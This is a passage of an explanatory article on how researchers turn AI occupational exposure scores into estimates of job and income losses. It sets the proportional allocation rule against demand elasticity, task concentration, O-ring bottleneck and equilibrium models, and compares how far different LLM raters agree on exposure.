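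The researchers also varied the size of the shocks across 50 scenarios, with job losses of up to 10% and pay rises of up to 5%. In the richest third of households, disposable income fell by about 6% in the worst case and rose by about 4% in the best. Changes in net government revenue from income tax, social insurance and welfare ranged from a fall of nearly a quarter to a rise of 14%.

In every scenario, richer households were affected more than poorer ones. The scenarios test how much the results depend on the total job loss, but they can't reveal a mistake in how it is divided, because under the proportional rule a change in the total changes every occupation's loss by the same percentage. If the total doubles to 14%, keyboard clerks lose 36% of their jobs and health professionals still lose none.

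### Where the 7% came from

The 7% comes from a March 2023 Goldman Sachs report, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which Doorley and colleagues cite as Briggs and Kodnani. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues judged that AI could automate 13 of the 39 general work activities in O\*NET, up to level 4 on a 7-level difficulty scale (level 4 includes determining the interest cost of financing a new building). They assumed that AI could not automate occupations that involve a lot of physical or outdoor work, and estimated that it could do about a quarter of all work in the United States.

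They used a threshold to turn exposure into job losses. "For illustration", they assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least 50% of the work, weighted by importance and complexity. They assumed it would assist workers where it could do 10 to 49%, and have little effect below that. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7% of American workers, assist 63% and have little effect on the other 30%.

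The threshold rule and the proportional rule give very different results. In the four-occupation example, with a threshold of 0.5, all the clerks and programmers lose their jobs, 300 in all, and no nurses do. An occupation with 49% of its work exposed loses no jobs, while one with 50% exposed loses all of them. The proportional rule avoids this jump, but it cannot produce the total number of jobs lost.

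Doorley and colleagues therefore took their total from one set of assumptions and divided it using another. The threshold rule puts the 7% entirely in highly exposed jobs, and Hatzius and colleagues expected replacement mainly in legal and administrative work. Doorley and colleagues spread the same percentage over 38 of their 39 groups. Their group of legal, social and cultural professionals loses 7.5%, close to the average, partly because C-AIOE is lower for lawyers.

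A more consistent approach would take the total and the weights from the same source. Hatzius and colleagues' exposure figures are shares of work, so they have a more meaningful zero than C-AIOE. If AI could do 25% of all work and 7% of jobs disappeared, each occupation's rate of loss would be 0.28 times its exposure. Office and administrative workers, with an exposure of 46%, would lose about 13% of their jobs. Legal workers would lose 12%, construction workers 1.7%, and maintenance and repair workers 1.1%. The total would still depend on a threshold chosen for illustration.

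A lost job also means something different in each study. Hatzius and colleagues expected most displaced workers to find new jobs that were only slightly less productive, and expected the effects to be spread over the ten years after about half of businesses had adopted AI. In the Irish study, everyone who loses a job is still out of work when the researchers measure incomes. In its 2025 update, Goldman put displacement at 6 to 7% but expected unemployment to rise by only half a percentage point during the transition. The Irish income losses are therefore closer to a worst case for a 7% shock than to a forecast.

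The pay rise has a similar problem. The Irish study raises wages once, by 2.6%. The figure comes from Hatzius and colleagues, where it is the median of five estimates of how many percentage points AI adoption adds to a firm's annual productivity growth. A single 2.6% rise could be too high if employers don't pass on all of a productivity gain, or too low if the gains repeat over several years.

Doorley and colleagues suggest that their central scenario could be an upper bound, but other estimates go higher. Goldman Sachs gave a range of 3 to 14% for displacement in its 2025 update. In the French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026) found that published estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI ran from 5% to 60%, and warned that exposed jobs will not necessarily disappear. Because the range is so wide, a researcher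 can get almost any total by changing the definition of exposure.

### Tipping points

Researchers can also estimate each occupation's loss directly and add up the results, which avoids choosing a total in advance. Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, did this for its American AI Jobs Risk Index in March 2026. It estimated that 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs, or about 6%, are at risk over the next two to five years. Writers and authors have the highest estimated rate of loss, at 57%, followed by computer programmers and web designers at 55%.

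The calculation starts with records of conversations with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Digital Planet used them to estimate how far people already automate each task, assuming that the most automated tasks had reached 25%. It then moved every task the same distance along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which automation rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as it approaches 100%. If p is the automated share of a task, its position on the curve is:

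x = ln(p / (1 − p))

The central scenario adds 5 to every x. A task that is 1% automated moves from −4.6 to 0.4, which corresponds to 60% automated. A task that is 10% automated reaches 94%, and one that is 25% automated reaches 98%.

Digital Planet converted lost tasks into lost jobs using a statistical relationship that David Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from employment changes over recent decades. The relationship accounts for the amount of work removed and the expertise needed for the work that remains, which affects how many people are qualified to do it. The group then reduced its loss estimates for physical occupations.

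Current use may be a poor guide to dividing future job losses, because relative differences between occupations shrink as AI spreads along a logistic curve. Tasks that are 1% and 10% automated today differ by a factor of ten, and dividing losses in proportion to current use would keep that ratio. On Digital Planet's curve, however, those tasks end up 60% and 94% automated.

The size of the total also affects how the losses are divided. The index's total ranges from 2.7 million jobs under slower adoption to 19.5 million under faster adoption. Proportional allocation would increase every occupation's loss by the same factor, about seven. On a logistic curve, automation can't rise much further for tasks that are already mostly automated, but it rises steeply for others. The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* describes 33 "tipping point" occupations,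 with 4.9 million workers, whose estimated losses go from under 10% to over 40% depending on how quickly adoption accelerates.

The index's job losses are roughly proportional to the automation it projects, though not to current AI use. Each additional percentage point of automation goes with about 0.75 points of job loss.

Digital Planet's method accounts for factors that the proportional rule ignores, but it needs more assumptions. The group chose the 25% starting point and the distance of 5 along the curve. Its methodology gives no fixed way to convert that distance into years, so the horizon of two to five years does not follow from the calculation. The index also leaves out jobs that AI creates. A simple division with a clearly stated total may be easier to criticize and correct than a detailed one that depends on several uncertain parameters.

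### Adding up losses by region and industry

Estimates for occupations can also produce estimates for places. The researcher multiplies each occupation's rate of loss by the number of local people who do that work, then adds up the results. Suppose the example economy consists of two towns with 500 workers each:

| | Office town | Building town |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 150 | 50 |
| Programmers | 80 | 20 |
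| Nurses | 120 | 180 |
| Builders | 150 | 250 |
| Average exposure | 0.384 | 0.176 |
| Jobs lost | 48 | 22 |
| Rate of loss | 9.6% | 4.4% |

The losses still add up to 70. Under proportional allocation, a town's rate of loss can be calculated directly by multiplying its average exposure by the same 0.25 that applies to occupations. The zero-point problem also affects the towns. Adding 0.2 to every score would bring their rates of loss closer together, to 8.5% and 5.5%.

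Digital Planet calculated average exposure in this way for every American metropolitan area, using a separate exposure score that combines AIOE, suitability for machine learning and the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. In Abilene, Texas, 50 people work as chief executives, an occupation with a score of 0.63, so they add 31.5 to the city's total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5, and dividing it by the 63,940 workers in occupations with scores gives an average of 0.50. Digital Planet leaves workers in occupations without a score out of both numbers, which is better than treating them as unexposed.

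The index's estimates of job losses can be added up in the same way. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, has the highest rate of any metropolitan area, at 9.9%. In the state ranking, the District of Columbia comes first, at 11.3%. Among industries, Digital Planet estimates losses of 18.3% in information, which includes publishing and software, and 0.6% in hotels and restaurants. Health care has a rate of only 3.6% but would lose more jobs than information, about 819,000 compared with 522,000, because it employs many more people.

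Comparing the shares of jobs and wage income lost shows whether an industry's losses fall more on its higher-paid or lower-paid workers. Manufacturing loses 4.3% of its jobs but 6.0% of its wage income, because the losses are mostly in offices, where pay is higher than on the factory floor. Finance and insurance loses 16.5% of its jobs but only 14.6% of its wage income.

These sums apply the same rate of loss to an occupation everywhere, so the differences between places come only from their mix of occupations. If banks in New York adopt AI years before small firms in Abilene, clerks in the two cities will have different risks even though their scores are the same. The sums would then understate New York's losses and overstate Abilene's.

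## The case that labour demand does not follow exposure

The proportional rule never gives an occupation more jobs. Critics say this is a mistake, because AI can make an occupation's work so much cheaper or better that employers want more of it. They argue that occupations with the same exposure score can lose jobs, gain jobs or keep the same number, depending on how customers respond to lower prices, how exposure varies across an occupation's tasks, how those tasks depend on each other, and how much expertise the remaining work needs.

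### Lower prices

Suppose firms compete, labour is their only cost and wages stay the same. The price of their product is then the wage divided by output per worker, A. If AI saves a fifth of the time the work takes, each worker produces 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much, and the price falls by 20%.

What happens to jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, the quantity sold is proportional to A^ε. Employment is that quantity divided by output per worker, so it is proportional to:

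A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1)

With A at 1.25, the results are:

| ε | Quantity sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −20% |
| 0.5 | +11.8% | −10.6% |
| 1 | +25% | No change |
| 2 | +56.3% | +25% |

The simplest justification for the proportional rule assumes that customers buy the same amount whatever the price, as in the first row. In the earlier four-occupation example, 100 programmers save 15% of their time and lose 15 jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, they would gain about 8 jobs.

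Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can later make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, the firm dismisses nine people. If a lower price attracts enough new buyers, the firm hires more workers.

The economist James Bessen found that employment in American cotton textiles, steel and car making grew for decades while machines raised output per worker, then fell while output per worker kept rising. He argues that this happened because demand becomes less elastic as people get more of what they want. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, so they bought much more cloth when the price fell. Once they had plenty of clothes, further price cuts increased sales only a little. An elasticity measured today may therefore be a poor guide to the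 effects of AI over ten years.

Bessen also studied bank tellers. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but they made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* uses the same case to illustrate that firms often reorganize work and expand at the same time.

The formula probably overstates the protection that lower prices give most occupations, because an occupation's pay is usually only part of a product's cost. If its pay makes up half of the cost, saving a fifth of its time lowers the price by 10% instead of 20%. Even with an elasticity of 2, employment then falls by about 1% instead of rising by 25%. If its pay makes up a tenth of the cost, the price falls by 2% and employment by about 17%. Payroll clerks in a hospital could therefore lose jobs almost in proportion to the time saved, even if demand for care rises sharply when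 its price falls. The proportional rule is a better approximation for support staff like these than for workers whose pay makes up most of the product's cost.

Elasticities also have to differ among occupations to change the ranking. If every occupation had an elasticity of 0.5, the more exposed ones would still lose a larger share of their jobs. But the differences don't have to be extreme. An occupation that saves 10% of its time and has an elasticity of 0 loses 10% of its jobs, while one that saves 30% and has an elasticity of 0.8 loses only 7%.

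### Exposure concentrated in a few tasks

In an earlier example, the proportional rule gave the same rate of job loss to an occupation whose tasks all score 0.5 and to one with half its tasks scoring 0.9 and half scoring 0.1. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, give a reason to expect smaller losses in the second occupation.

If AI takes over one task, workers can spend the time they save on their other tasks. A program that files expense reports has this effect. If AI does part of every task, as a customer service chatbot might, workers have nothing less exposed to move to. In simplified form, the model is:

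change in employment ≈ −a × mean exposure + b × concentration + c × the firm's growth

Concentration is the variance of exposure across tasks, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. It is 0 for the first occupation in the example and 0.4² = 0.16 for the second. The model implies that b is positive, but a can have either sign. It is positive if firms find it easier to replace labour with machines within a task than to switch from other occupations' work to the work that has become cheaper.

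To test the model, Hampole and colleagues used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements from publicly traded companies, mostly covering 2014 to 2023. They looked for employees who built AI tools for their firms and used a language model to extract what each tool was for, such as forecasting fraud in car loans. They then matched more than a million of these uses to O\*NET tasks with similar meanings. The same occupation gets different scores at different firms because firms such as JPMorgan and Walmart use AI for different things.

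Employers asked less often for skills related to exposed tasks. When a task's exposure at a firm was one standard deviation higher, the related skills' share of the skills in the firm's job advertisements fell by about 2% over five years, compared with other tasks in the same occupation there.

Measuring the effect on employment was harder, because firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. The researchers used companies' tendency to recruit from the same universities for years. The bank State Street hires heavily from New England, while its competitor BNY Mellon hires more from Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities later produces more AI specialists, the bank that recruits there can adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects.

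In the preferred estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's AI adoption added 6.8 percentage points to its employment growth over five years.

Together, these effects produce a pattern very different from dividing job losses in proportion to exposure. Relative to average employment growth, AI reduced employment by 2.2% in business and financial occupations and by 1.3% in architecture and engineering. It reduced employment by 4.6% in food preparation and serving, where few tasks were exposed, because restaurants and similar employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly. Legal occupations, which had little direct exposure to the AI of that period, gained 7.6%,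 mainly because their employers grew.

These estimates also give some support to exposure scores. Most scores measure mean exposure, and its effect within firms was negative and about twice as large as the effect of concentration. Occupations with high mean exposure also tended to have high concentration, but if both rise by one standard deviation, the occupation's share still falls by about 7%. Mean exposure is therefore a reasonable starting point for predicting which jobs a particular company would cut.

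The results mainly describe AI that companies built for themselves before chatbots were common, and Hampole and colleagues warn that generative AI will probably affect different tasks. The method compares occupations with one another, so it cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. AI exposure and adoption together explained about 16% of the variation in employment growth among occupations, and task exposure accounted for roughly half of that, so neither exposure alone nor the more detailed model would have predicted most of the differences between occupations.

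### Bottleneck tasks

In some jobs, one badly done task spoils the rest. A cook can ruin a meal by getting one step of the recipe wrong. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply Kremer's idea to machines. In their model, the value of a worker's output is found by multiplying together the quality of each task, which depends on how much time the worker spends on it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

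Suppose a job has three tasks and a six-hour day, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.3 to its quality. A worker who divides the day equally does each task at a quality of 0.6. A machine can do any of the tasks at the same quality, 0.6:

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 |
| One | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486 |
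| Two | 6 | 1.8 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.8 = 0.648 |
| All three | – | – | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 |

Automating one task with a machine no better than the worker was more than doubles output. A machine half as good would still raise output slightly, to 0.243. But automating the last task returns output to its starting level, so the firm has a strong reason to keep the worker until machines improve a lot. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that simply average task exposure overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

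The order of tasks may also matter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a theory in which the gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it, because firms gain most from automating a whole chain of steps. Two occupations with the same share of exposed tasks could then have very different gains from automation.

Imas uses the O-ring model to argue that people worry about the wrong jobs. A management consultant does research, data analysis, presentations, client meetings and other tasks, so AI that takes over some of them leaves more time for the rest. A long-haul lorry driver mostly drives, so automating driving would leave little else to do. The firm also has more reason to automate the last task in a job. If automating a task costs $10 million, the firm saves the worker's whole wage when no other tasks remain, but it still needs the worker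 when 19 others do. Most exposure scores for language models put consultants far above drivers, so a division of job losses based on those scores would fall far more heavily on consultants.

The bottleneck argument rests mostly on theory and examples so far, and the examples may make it look stronger than it is. In the model, quality rises in proportion to time, which is why the last task reaches 1.8. But a receptionist who spends three times as long greeting each patient will not do it three times as well. If extra time adds little, employers will probably reduce hours instead.

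Higher output per worker can also reduce employment. In the table, automating one task raises output per worker by 125%. Employment then falls by a third if wages stay the same, demand has an elasticity of 0.5, and customers treat better work like a larger quantity of it. If the tasks were independent, saving a third of the time would raise output per worker by 50%, and employment would fall by only 18%. The O-ring model therefore gives more support to the claim that partial automation can raise pay than to the claim that it protects jobs.

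The protection may also end suddenly. A reader replied to Imas that firms have little reason to automate such a job until only one task remains, and then have a strong reason to automate that one too. Workers would become increasingly valuable until the employer no longer needed them. Neither a score that rises gradually as AI improves nor a record of the occupation's recent employment and pay would give much warning of this.

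### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. Like del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, they expect pay to rise when machines take over the easy parts of a job and to fall when machines take over the expert parts. They also expect employment to fall in the first case, because fewer people are qualified for the job, and to rise in the second, because more people are. Unlike the price argument, theirs depends mainly on the supply of qualified workers.

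Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both had many tasks that computers could do, but the effects on the two occupations differed. Accounting clerks lost mostly routine recording and calculation, and kept work such as finding the reasons for discrepancies. Their pay rose and their numbers fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over more of the demanding work, such as working out prices. Their pay fell and their numbers rose.

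To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson used the wording of task descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task required. They followed more than 300 occupations from 1980 to 2018, according to MIT's Sloan School of Management. Wages rose and employment fell where automation removed inexpert tasks, and the opposite happened where it removed expert tasks. This helps explain why computers reduced employment in many routine occupations but often raised the pay of those who stayed.

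Taxi drivers are an extreme case. Satellite navigation made detailed knowledge of a city's streets much less valuable. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the real impact of automation on jobs* reports that the number of American taxi drivers rose by 249% between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated. Proofreaders had the opposite experience, as spell-checkers removed the easy part of their work. In a talk at Stanford, Autor called exposure "not a very useful term" because people take it to mean job loss.

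Navigation can't account for all the growth in taxi driving, since apps such as Uber also made it much easier for drivers to find passengers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* cites some early evidence on AI itself, from a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026). The study found slightly higher wages in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch for jobs where the exposed tasks were the less skilled ones. This supports the theory's prediction about pay, but not its prediction about employment.

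Most exposure scores don't distinguish expert tasks from inexpert ones, though researchers could add this distinction. Adding it may not greatly change how job losses are divided among occupations. Digital Planet's American index already uses Autor and Thompson's estimates, and its job losses are still roughly proportional to the automation it projects. The distinction matters more for a study of household incomes, because an occupation can gain jobs while its existing workers' pay falls.

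The framework in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) covers scenarios from gradual automation to an economy that no longer needs human labour. Autor and Thompson warn that it is very difficult to know which occupations will do well. To predict even the direction of change for one occupation, a researcher would have to know which of its tasks AI will take over and how much expertise the remaining tasks require.

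### An equilibrium model for Australia

Researchers who accept these arguments can use exposure as one input to a model of the whole economy. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, built such a model for Australia with 45 industries and 97 occupations.

Firms in the model choose the cheapest of three methods for each task: a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment with AI. Exposure scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, determine how many tasks in each occupation suit each method. The agency adapted the ILO's approach but scores augmentation and automation separately for every occupation. Cheaper work then changes prices, sales, investment and wages, and people move between occupations in response.

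In the central scenario, which represents the economy after roughly 20 years, workers use AI for 46.7% of the tasks people did before, and machines take over 9.1%. Clerical and administrative occupations lose 187,000 jobs, professionals lose 78,000 and sales workers lose 23,000, out of a workforce of 17.3 million. Technicians and trades workers gain 124,000, and machine operators and drivers gain 75,000.

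Two professional groups show how far the results can depart from exposure:

| | Engineering professionals | School teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation score | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Automation score | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Change in jobs from AI and other substitution | −170,200 | −61,400 |
| Change in jobs from industries' growth | +217,700 | +54,000 |
| Net change (rounded) | +47,400 | −7,300 |

Engineers and teachers have almost the same automation scores, but engineers gain jobs and teachers lose them. Many engineers work in industries that grow because firms invest and export more. Demand for schooling grows less, so some of the labour that AI saves in schools moves to other parts of the economy. Allocating job losses in proportion to the automation scores would have given the two groups nearly equal rates of loss.

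At the top of the scale, however, the model's results largely match the scores. General clerks, with an automation score of 0.78, lose 62,000 jobs, more than any other occupation. Delivery drivers, who are among the most automatable manual workers, also lose jobs, while most manual occupations gain them. This match shows that adding prices, wages and trade need not overturn the ranking of the most exposed occupations, but it is not independent evidence for the scores, because Lennox and Dixon used them to build the model.

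The model cannot be used to divide a total such as 7% among occupations, because Lennox and Dixon hold total employment fixed. Every job lost in one occupation is matched by a job gained in another, and nobody is unemployed. That may be a fair assumption for an economy that has had 20 years to adjust, but it rules out the kind of loss that the Irish study was meant to examine.

The results also depend on details of AI that nobody has measured well. One is how unevenly productivity gains are spread across tasks. If a few tasks have very large gains, national output rises much more, but mostly the same occupations gain and lose. Another is whether the tasks best suited to augmentation are also best suited to automation. Changing this assumption changes which occupations lose jobs. Across all the variations Lennox and Dixon tried, the long-run rise in output ranged from 18.3% to 45.9%.

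### OpenAI's four groups

OpenAI's economists published a simpler alternative for the United States in April 2026. Two months later, *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) adapted it for Europe. In addition to exposure, the framework accounts for whether people remain necessary to the work and how much more of it customers would buy if it became cheaper.

A person may be necessary for physical work such as nursing, for relationships such as those between teachers and pupils, or because someone must be legally accountable, as a guardian is. Richmond excludes cases where customers merely prefer a human. The framework also estimates what would happen to employment if AI made workers 10% more productive in the exposed tasks. It subtracts the labour saved from the labour needed for additional sales. Each occupation then goes into one of four groups:

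| Group | Rule in the European version | Share of EU jobs | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less immediate change | Exposure below 50% | 47% | 46% |
| May grow with AI | Exposure of at least 50%, and additional sales add more work than AI saves | 12% | 12% |
| Will reorganize | Exposure of at least 50% and no net gain, but people remain necessary or the loss is under about 0.5% | 27% | 24% |
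| Higher automation potential | Exposure of at least 50%, a larger loss, and no clear need for a person | 14% | 18% |

Richmond estimates that, for the median European occupation, a 10% lower price would raise the quantity bought by about 7% over two to three years, an elasticity of 0.7. Under the simple price formula, saving a fifth of work time would then reduce employment by about 6.5%, roughly a third of the loss implied by the proportional rule's simplest justification. If this estimate is right, increased demand offsets only part of the job losses in a typical occupation.

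However, OpenAI used a model to estimate the elasticities and employment effects from descriptions of occupations, rather than measuring them from data on prices and sales. Some of the results are hard to believe. For example, travel agents count as an occupation where lower prices would increase demand, but the calculation changes only the price and holds the product fixed. A traveller who can plan a trip with a chatbot may not want a travel agent even at a lower price.

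The 50% cut-off creates a jump similar to the one in Goldman Sachs' threshold rule. An occupation with 49% exposure counts as facing less immediate change, regardless of the answers to the other questions. Richmond describes the groups as a map for preparation, not a forecast, and they include no rates of job loss. Anyone dividing total job losses among occupations would still have to decide how much faster the fourth group loses jobs than the third.

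### What the alternatives have to assume

| | Proportional rule | Lennox and Dixon | Richmond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change in jobs | Chosen by the researcher | Zero | Not estimated |
| Use of AI | In the simplest case, the same fraction of exposed work everywhere | Firms choose the cheapest method for each task | The same 10% productivity gain in exposed tasks |
| Response to lower prices | In the simplest case, none | Follows from assumed elasticities throughout the economy | Estimated by a model for each occupation |
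| Need for a person | Only if the score includes it | Only through scores and costs | Judged from occupation descriptions |
| Result | A rate of loss | A gain or a loss | One of four groups |

The proportional rule leaves out demand, wages, investment and trade, which amounts to assuming that none of them would change the pattern of losses. Price effects, differences in concentration and bottlenecks are good reasons to doubt this. However, a model with more parameters would not necessarily be more accurate, because errors in the parameters can be worse than leaving them out.

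Suppose AI saves a fifth of the time in an occupation whose true price elasticity of demand is 0.5, so that employment falls by 10.6%. A researcher who estimates the elasticity at 1.5 will predict a rise of 11.8%, while one who ignores prices will predict a fall of 20%. The second prediction overstates the loss, but it is closer and correctly predicts a fall. Good evidence on prices and sales exists for some occupations but not others, so a researcher could start with exposure and adjust the weights only where that evidence is strong.

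## Does the choice of score change the result?

The proportional rule and more detailed models such as Lennox and Dixon's both start from exposure scores, so an unreliable score weakens both. Researchers usually test reliability by checking whether different scores correlate, or whether they give similar results in a study of employment. Neither test is enough when the scores are used to divide job losses, because two scores can correlate perfectly and still produce different divisions.

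### Which errors change the division

The earlier four-occupation economy had 1,000 workers and lost 70 jobs. The table shows how three changes to the scores would affect each occupation's rate of loss:

| Scores | Correlation with the original | Clerks | Programmers | Nurses | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0) | – | 20% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Every score halved | 1.00 | 20% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
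| Every score squared | 0.97 | 25.5% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Clerks and programmers swapped | 0.90 | 16.2% | 21.5% | 5.4% | 0% |

Halving every score does not change how job losses are divided among occupations, because the proportional rule uses only the ratios between scores. But if a researcher also derives the total number of losses from the same scores, as Goldman Sachs did by counting jobs above a threshold, halving the scores can change that total.

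Squaring the scores keeps the occupations in the same order but changes the spacing between them. It moves about 11 of the 70 job losses to clerks, mostly from nurses. Swapping clerks and programmers changes the order but moves only about 8 job losses. A rank correlation compares only the order, so it would be a perfect 1 for the squared scores and would not reflect the larger of the two errors.

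Adding a constant to every score also changes the division of job losses, and it is even harder to detect, because both kinds of correlation between the original and shifted scores remain 1. A study of whether employment fell more in exposed occupations would not reveal the shift either, because such studies depend on differences between scores, which stay the same.

### One rubric, several AI raters

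Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models rate the same tasks using the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%.

Summaries of the study describe these figures differently. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* counts four models, because it includes the original GPT-4 alongside ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. It reports that the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51%, and the share of occupations at high risk from 3% to 51%. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), instead gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Northwestern's version is probably right, since 51 divided by 14 is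 about 3.6, the ratio the study reports for average exposure.

Raters disagree partly because some count more tasks as exposed than others. If one rater counts 14% of tasks as exposed and another counts 51%, they must disagree on at least 37% of tasks and can agree on at most 63%. If each picked that share of tasks at random, they would agree on about 49%. If the 57% agreement comes from such a pair, it is roughly halfway between 49% and 63%, so the raters differed both in how strict they were and in which tasks they picked. Only the difference in strictness could cancel out when job losses are divided among occupations, and only if it changed every occupation's score by the same proportion.

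Yin and colleagues also used the ratings in statistical models of employment. For individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one rater's scores, and positive but not significant with another's. A difference in scale could change the size of an estimate but not its sign, so the raters must also have differed in how they ordered or spaced the occupations. The opinion piece's claim that higher exposure predicted employment gains under one model is too strong, because that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

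Northwestern University says that four AI models' rankings of occupations by exposure barely correlate. Its example is accountants, whom Claude 4.5 rated highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 ranked much lower. But Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, found correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 between the same four models across 682 occupations.

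The two findings may refer to different totals. Claude 4.5 put most of the tasks that need additional software into the category for tasks that a chatbot alone can speed up. Raters would then differ greatly on a total that counts only the chatbot category, and less on one that also counts the software category. GPT-4 and the human raters showed the same pattern in 2023.

AI raters can agree closely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used a different rubric and three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Their average occupation scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and the first two models' scores correlated at 0.97 across occupations. The closer agreement may be due to a clearer rubric or to models becoming more alike.

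Agreement among the AI raters does not show that they are right. Yin and colleagues call the method circular because language models are judging what language models can do. But the broad ranking does not seem to depend on this circularity. AIOE, which relies on a survey of people, correlates at 0.82 to 0.88 with the scores from the four AI raters in Ogut and Yin's data. The circularity could still affect the level of the scores or their zero point, and a correlation cannot be used to test either.

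### Six scores and one outlier

Besides the four AI raters' scores and AIOE, Ogut and Yin included Michael Webb's patent-based AI score. It was almost uncorrelated with the other five (0.03 to 0.10), an even weaker relationship than Schaal reported.

Ogut and Yin then used factor analysis, which looks for a common component behind several measures. The four AI ratings and AIOE had correlations between 0.90 and 0.96 with this component, while Webb's score had a correlation of 0.07. Ogut and Yin concluded that Webb's score measures something else, closer to where inventors are trying to replace human work. Averaging it with the others would make little sense, but its low correlation doesn't mean it predicts job losses less well.

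The common component may have little to do with AI. Ogut and Yin also summarized 232 O\*NET ratings of skills, abilities, knowledge and working conditions in a single number, without using any AI exposure score. Reading, writing and computer use raised it, while strength, manual dexterity and repair work lowered it. Its rank correlation with their combined exposure score was 0.87. The scores therefore agree largely because they all separate office work from manual work, so their agreement is much weaker evidence about which office workers are most exposed.

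In a 2024 survey covering 333 of the occupations, the share of workers who said they used AI had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the combined score. Bick and colleagues found a closer relationship in their later survey.

The choice among the five similar scores made little difference to the employment estimates. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with employment 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points lower after 2022, so the largest estimate was 1.3 times the smallest. Webb's score gave an estimate of +0.02 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Ogut and Yin describe the six estimates as differing by a factor of eleven, but that factor compares the largest negative estimate with Webb's.

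The choice of years mattered more than the choice of score. The pandemic had shifted employment towards exposed occupations in 2020 and 2021, and when Ogut and Yin left those years out, their combined estimate went from −0.24 to +0.04 points and was no longer statistically significant. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word*, also found consistent results across five exposure measures. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, unemployment in their data had risen less among the more exposed workers.

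The choice of score may change how job losses are divided among occupations even when it barely changes the employment estimate. Ogut and Yin found that the five scores are spaced differently. Compared with the average, ChatGPT-5's ratings rise faster among the most exposed occupations, and Claude 4.5's rise faster among the least exposed. By their calculation, these differences add only 1 to 2% uncertainty to the employment estimate. But that estimate combines all occupations into one number, whereas dividing job losses requires each occupation's own score. Squaring the scores in the earlier example showed how much spacing can affect the division.

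Scores also differ because they cover different technologies. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) measures automation more broadly, including physical work. Its summary score for occupations correlates at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with AIOE, the 2023 ratings and Frey and Osborne's probabilities. But the share of exposure that it attributes to technology resembling language models correlates at 0.78 with GPT-4's 2023 ratings, and its share for physical work correlates at 0.72 with Webb's robot score. The right score therefore depends on which technologies are assumed to cause the job losses.

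### What context and calibration change

Mouchel and colleagues tested how design choices affect a score by building an index that anyone can recalculate. Seven openly available models rated 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, using a 2026 version of the halving-time rubric. The researchers produced four versions of the index by switching two features on and off.

The first feature is the context given to the models, which includes relevant news and research passages and information about working conditions, such as how often people in the occupation talk face to face. The models are also instructed to split each task into parts and base the rating on the parts that take the most time. Court reporters, for example, might use AI to tidy a transcript, but that would not make the task exposed if they spend most of the time recording what people say in the room.

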